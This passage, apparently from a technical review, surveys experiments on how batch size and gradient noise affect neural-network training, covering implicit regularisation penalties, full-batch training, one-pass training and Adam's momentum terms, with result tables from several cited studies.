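Their experiment does not show that noise is unnecessary, because they kept much of it. They chose the square-root rule to keep the variance of the noise in one step, η²σ²/B, unchanged. Measured by η/B, the noise was 5.7 times weaker, but a batch of 4,096 is still less than a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set.

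A much larger study supported the view that tuning explains most of the disagreement. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, trained 168,160 models across 35 combinations of architecture, dataset and training algorithm. They tuned the step size, its schedule and the momentum separately for each batch size, and counted the steps each run needed to reach a target error. Doubling a small batch roughly halved the number of steps. Further increases saved fewer and fewer steps, and eventually none.

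This pattern would arise if gradient noise hindered training and larger batches reduced that noise. The convex bound for smooth losses has the same shape, since its noise term shrinks as the batch grows and its other term does not. Shallue and colleagues found no evidence that larger batches necessarily make models worse, though they said very large batches might need extra regularisation. They also found that no simple rule for adjusting the step size to the batch size worked in every case.

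Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, then found a case where noise did help. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 steps at every batch size, chose the best step size for each one from a grid, and always computed batch normalisation over groups of 64 examples.

| Batch size | Passes over the data | Final training loss | Test accuracy (%) |
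|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 0.232 | 93.5 |
| 2,048 | 400 | 0.058 | 94.9 |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 0.017 | 94.6 |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 0.019 | 92.5 |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 0.039 | 89.9 |

Noise hurt performance up to a batch size of 2,048, since reducing it improved both training loss and test accuracy. Test accuracy fell at larger batch sizes, even though all of them reached a lower training loss than 2,048 did. Stopping the run with a batch size of 16,384 earlier did not improve its test accuracy.

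SGD noise shrinks at very large batch sizes because the learning rate η can grow in proportion to the batch size B only until gradient descent becomes unstable.

Smith, Elsen and De also fixed the batch size at 64 and varied the length of training from 50 to 6,400 passes through the data. As training got longer, the step size that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, but the one that gave the best test accuracy fell only by a factor of 2. In convex theory, longer runs call for shorter steps. In this network, long steps early in training improved predictions even when there was ample time for short ones, so the benefit of η/B resembles that of a penalty with a fixed best strength. The experiments used only one shape of step-size schedule and one strength of explicit weight penalty, so a different penalty might have given large batches the same benefit.

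### Replacing the noise with a penalty

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues removed batch noise completely by training a ResNet-18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at every step. They changed the training procedure until the results matched those of a well-tuned SGD run.

| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images (%) |
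|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, same number of passes | 300 | 75.42 |
| Ten times as many passes and a gentler step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| Penalty on groups of 128 images added, step size doubled | 3,000 | 95.54 |
| Penalty on groups of 32 images instead | 3,000 | 95.68 |

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set length, here 0.25, which limits how far one step can move the weights. Without it, the training loss repeatedly jumped and then recovered.

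Geiping and colleagues applied the penalty that Smith, Dherin and colleagues derived for shuffled SGD to fixed groups of training images. The penalty is η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradients. Computing its gradient exactly would require second derivatives, so they approximated it by moving the weights a tiny distance along each group's gradient, computing the gradient again and using the difference. This takes one extra gradient computation per group.

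This is strong evidence that a penalty can replace the noise in this network, but the penalty closed little of the original gap. Of the 20.3 points between the full-batch baseline and the best full-batch run, longer training and a gentler schedule recovered 11.9, clipping recovered 6.5, and the penalty and the larger steps it made possible added only 1.8. Doubling the step size without the penalty did not help. Adding the same penalty to SGD raised its accuracy only from 95.70 to 95.81 per cent, within the variation between runs, as one would expect if SGD already had most of the benefit.

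Simple random noise was not an adequate substitute for SGD noise. Adding noise of fixed size to the full-batch gradient lowered accuracy to 61.41 per cent, and multiplying the gradient by random factors raised it only to 79.25 per cent. *Shape Matters* also found that the form of the noise mattered.

These runs still shifted and flipped the training images at random. To remove this randomness, Geiping and colleagues made ten fixed variants of every image in advance. Full-batch training on this larger dataset reached 95.11 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.20 for SGD. Without any altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17 per cent, while SGD reached 84.32 at its usual settings and 90.07 after retuning. The same full-batch recipe matched SGD on ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, and came within half a point of it on VGG-16 after a small change to the clipping.

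The method is much too slow for ordinary use because every step processes the whole training set. The experiments used only one dataset. They showed that noise is not necessary in these cases, but did not identify which property of the noise the penalty replaces.

Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, compared several candidate penalties on four image datasets. They trained a ResNet-18 with batches of 128 and 5,120, tuned the step size and penalty strength for each method, and computed the penalties on groups of 128 images within each large batch:

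- The gradient penalty is the one Geiping and colleagues used.
- The Fisher penalty also uses the squared length of a gradient, but computes the gradient with labels drawn at random from the model's own predictions instead of the true labels.
- The Jacobian penalty measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights, and counts every class and every example equally.

| Dataset | Batch of 128 | Batch of 5,120 | With gradient penalty | With Fisher penalty | With Jacobian penalty |
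|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.33 | 90.00 | 91.98 | 91.79 | 90.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.01 | 66.45 | 70.22 | 71.19 | 65.95 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 39.64 | 27.71 | 37.78 | 40.25 | 22.86 |
| SVHN | 93.69 | 90.37 | 92.77 | 93.72 | 91.76 |

The Fisher penalty recovered the small-batch accuracy on three datasets and most of it on CIFAR-10. The gradient penalty came close on all four. The Jacobian penalty recovered little and made accuracy worse on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The gradient of the loss is the Jacobian of the outputs multiplied by an error signal, which is large for examples the model gets wrong. Novack and colleagues suggest that this weighting of examples and classes matters, and that penalising the Jacobian alone is not enough.

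On CIFAR-100, increasing the group size from 128 to 2,560 lowered accuracy with the gradient penalty from 70.22 to 64.23 per cent, which is worse than with no penalty. The average squared length of the group gradients equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance between groups, and that variance is about 20 times smaller for the larger groups. Strengthening the penalty could restore the variance term, but it would also penalise the full gradient 20 times as much. The drop in accuracy is therefore evidence that the useful part of the penalty is the variance term, which comes from noise.

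Some results on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to CIFAR-100. Large-batch steps of a fixed length reached 92.10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost as good as SGD, but only 66.83 per cent on CIFAR-100, where SGD reached 71.21. A published method that adds noise that partly cancels between successive steps had beaten SGD on CIFAR-10, but Novack and colleagues could not get it above 67.54 per cent on CIFAR-100. The explanation that noise acts as a penalty held up in this wider test, although only on fairly small image datasets.

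### Seeing each example once

All these networks trained on the same images many times. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, compared repeated training with training in which nearly every example is new. They used three models:

- a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic dataset of five million images similar to CIFAR-10;
- a ConvNeXt-T on ImageNet, a large dataset of photographs, for ten passes with randomly altered images as an approximation to fresh data;
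- GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on C4, a collection of text from the web.

The repeated-data runs used a small part of each dataset, such as 50,000 images from CIFAR-5m or about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from C4.

When training reused the same data, larger batches reduced the test loss faster at first but levelled off at a higher loss than small batches. With fresh data, larger batches had a lower loss after any given number of steps, so noise only hurt training. Small batches still reached a lower loss for the same number of examples, because they took more steps.

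To check whether the noisier runs had settled on different solutions, Vyas and colleagues raised the batch size for GPT-2-small from 64 to 512 after 2,880 steps, 60 per cent of the way through the run. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the same curve, shifted in time, as a model trained with batches of 512 from the start. Lowering the batch size partway through had the opposite effect.

On CIFAR-5m, they also found that the noise from earlier small-batch training had no detectable effect on a model's later predictions. They switched one run from batches of 32 to batches of 512. Soon afterwards, its predicted probabilities differed from those of a model trained only with batches of 512 by about as much as two such models differ from each other when they start from different random weights.

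The golden path hypothesis of Vyas and colleagues holds that, with fresh data, SGD follows a noisy version of the path that GD would take, and moves onto that path once the noise falls. Their results are strong evidence against noise determining which solution SGD reaches in one-pass training, at least in terms of loss and predictions. They did not run GD itself, so this conclusion assumes that training with moderately large batches closely approximates the noiseless path.

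Convex theory gives the same ordering in the one-pass bound and in Paquette and colleagues' result for least squares. Vyas and colleagues proved a simpler version of that result for a quadratic loss. The clear difference between neural networks and least squares therefore appears with repeated data, where noise can improve a network but never a linear model.

Batch noise did not help in one-pass training, although regularisation can. On CIFAR-5m, a small penalty on the weights lowered the test loss even with fresh data, so it was not obvious in advance that noise would give no benefit.

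### Language models and Adam

These results matter for large language models because, as Cattaneo and Shigida note, developers have often pretrained them with a single pass over the data or less. Cattaneo and Shigida add that a shortage of high-quality text is making repeated passes more useful, and that some later stages of training also repeat their data. The benefit of noise found in experiments on image networks could return in those settings.

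In pretraining at a fixed budget, gradient noise mainly affects speed. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) compares batch sizes over one pass through the data, so smaller batches give noisier gradients but more steps. It illustrates the role of momentum with a toy problem that multiplies the true gradient by random factors. Training needed momentum when the factors varied little, as with a large batch, but plain SGD worked when they varied a lot. Smith, Elsen and De had found the same for the Wide ResNet, where momentum made no difference for batches of up to 512 and helped for larger ones. Momentum does not help with small batches because it speeds up progress limited mainly by curvature, and small-batch training is limited mainly by noise.

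*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) reports that the ranking of optimisers for language-model pretraining changes with the batch size even after extensive tuning, and that no principled rule for adjusting Muon, a recent alternative to Adam, works consistently. The paper traces this to differences between directions in the weights. In a noisy quadratic model, a 16-fold increase in batch size calls for steps about 4 times as long in directions where curvature is low relative to noise, and up to 16 times as long where it is high, so no single step size suits both.

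A test during pretraining supports this. Raising the batch size 16-fold partway through a run left a gap in the loss. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the sharpest 0.001 per cent of directions removed up to 59.5 per cent of that gap over the next 8 per cent of training, while doing the same in an equal number of random directions barely helped. This result concerns training speed, so it bears on how noise slows training and does not suggest that small batches lead to better minima.

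Cattaneo and Shigida studied whether noise acts as a penalty when the training method remembers past gradients. They first analysed shuffled SGD with momentum β. Its memory adds approximately

η · β/(2(1−β)²) · ‖∇F_S‖² + η · β/(2(1−β)(1+β)) · V/B

to the training loss, where V is the total variance of single-example gradients. For the usual β of 0.9, the factors are 45 and about 2.4. The first part is present without noise, so full-batch GD with momentum also has a penalty on large gradients. The noise part is larger only when the batch size is less than about a nineteenth of V/‖∇F_S‖².

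That ratio, which researchers call the simple noise scale, measures the noise in one example's gradient relative to the full gradient. In the two-target example it is 1/(w − 1)², which is 1/16 at w = 5 and 100 at w = 1.1. As the full gradient shrinks, the noise at a given batch size grows relative to it.

Adam has two kinds of memory. It averages past gradients with a decay rate β₁ and past squared gradients with a decay rate β₂, usually 0.9 and 0.999, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. Without noise, the memory adds a term whose sign depends on

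β₁/(1−β₁) − β₂/(1−β₂)

At the usual settings this is 9 − 999 = −990. Because this is negative, Adam's memory biases training towards points where the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries is large. Cattaneo and Shigida use this sum as an approximate measure of sharpness, so full-batch Adam is biased towards sharp regions. Batch noise adds a positive term, proportional to the noise scale divided by B, which works against that bias.

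With β₁ fixed at 0.9, they predict that raising β₂ strengthens the bias towards flat regions when the batch size is well below twice the noise scale, and weakens it when well above. The calculation keeps only the leading effects of noise and replaces the noise in each weight with an overall average, so it predicts the direction of the change but not its size.

They tested this on a small Transformer language model, trained on the WikiText-2 dataset until it overfitted. With small batches, a larger β₂ mostly improved the best validation score, but this trend gradually reversed as the batch size grew. They then trained a Llama 3-type model with 280 million weights on about 25 billion tokens without repeating any data. Again, the trends in validation loss and sharpness with increasing β₂ reversed between the small and the large batch.

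This supports the account of noise as a penalty and extends it to one-pass training of a language model. It is consistent with the results of Vyas and colleagues, because it compares values of β₂ at the same batch size and does not show that noisier training reaches a lower loss. Cattaneo and Shigida also cite recent findings that sharper pretrained models lose more accuracy when their weights are stored at lower precision, and forget more when training continues on new data. Noise during pretraining could therefore affect how a model behaves later, even if it does not lower the pretraining loss.
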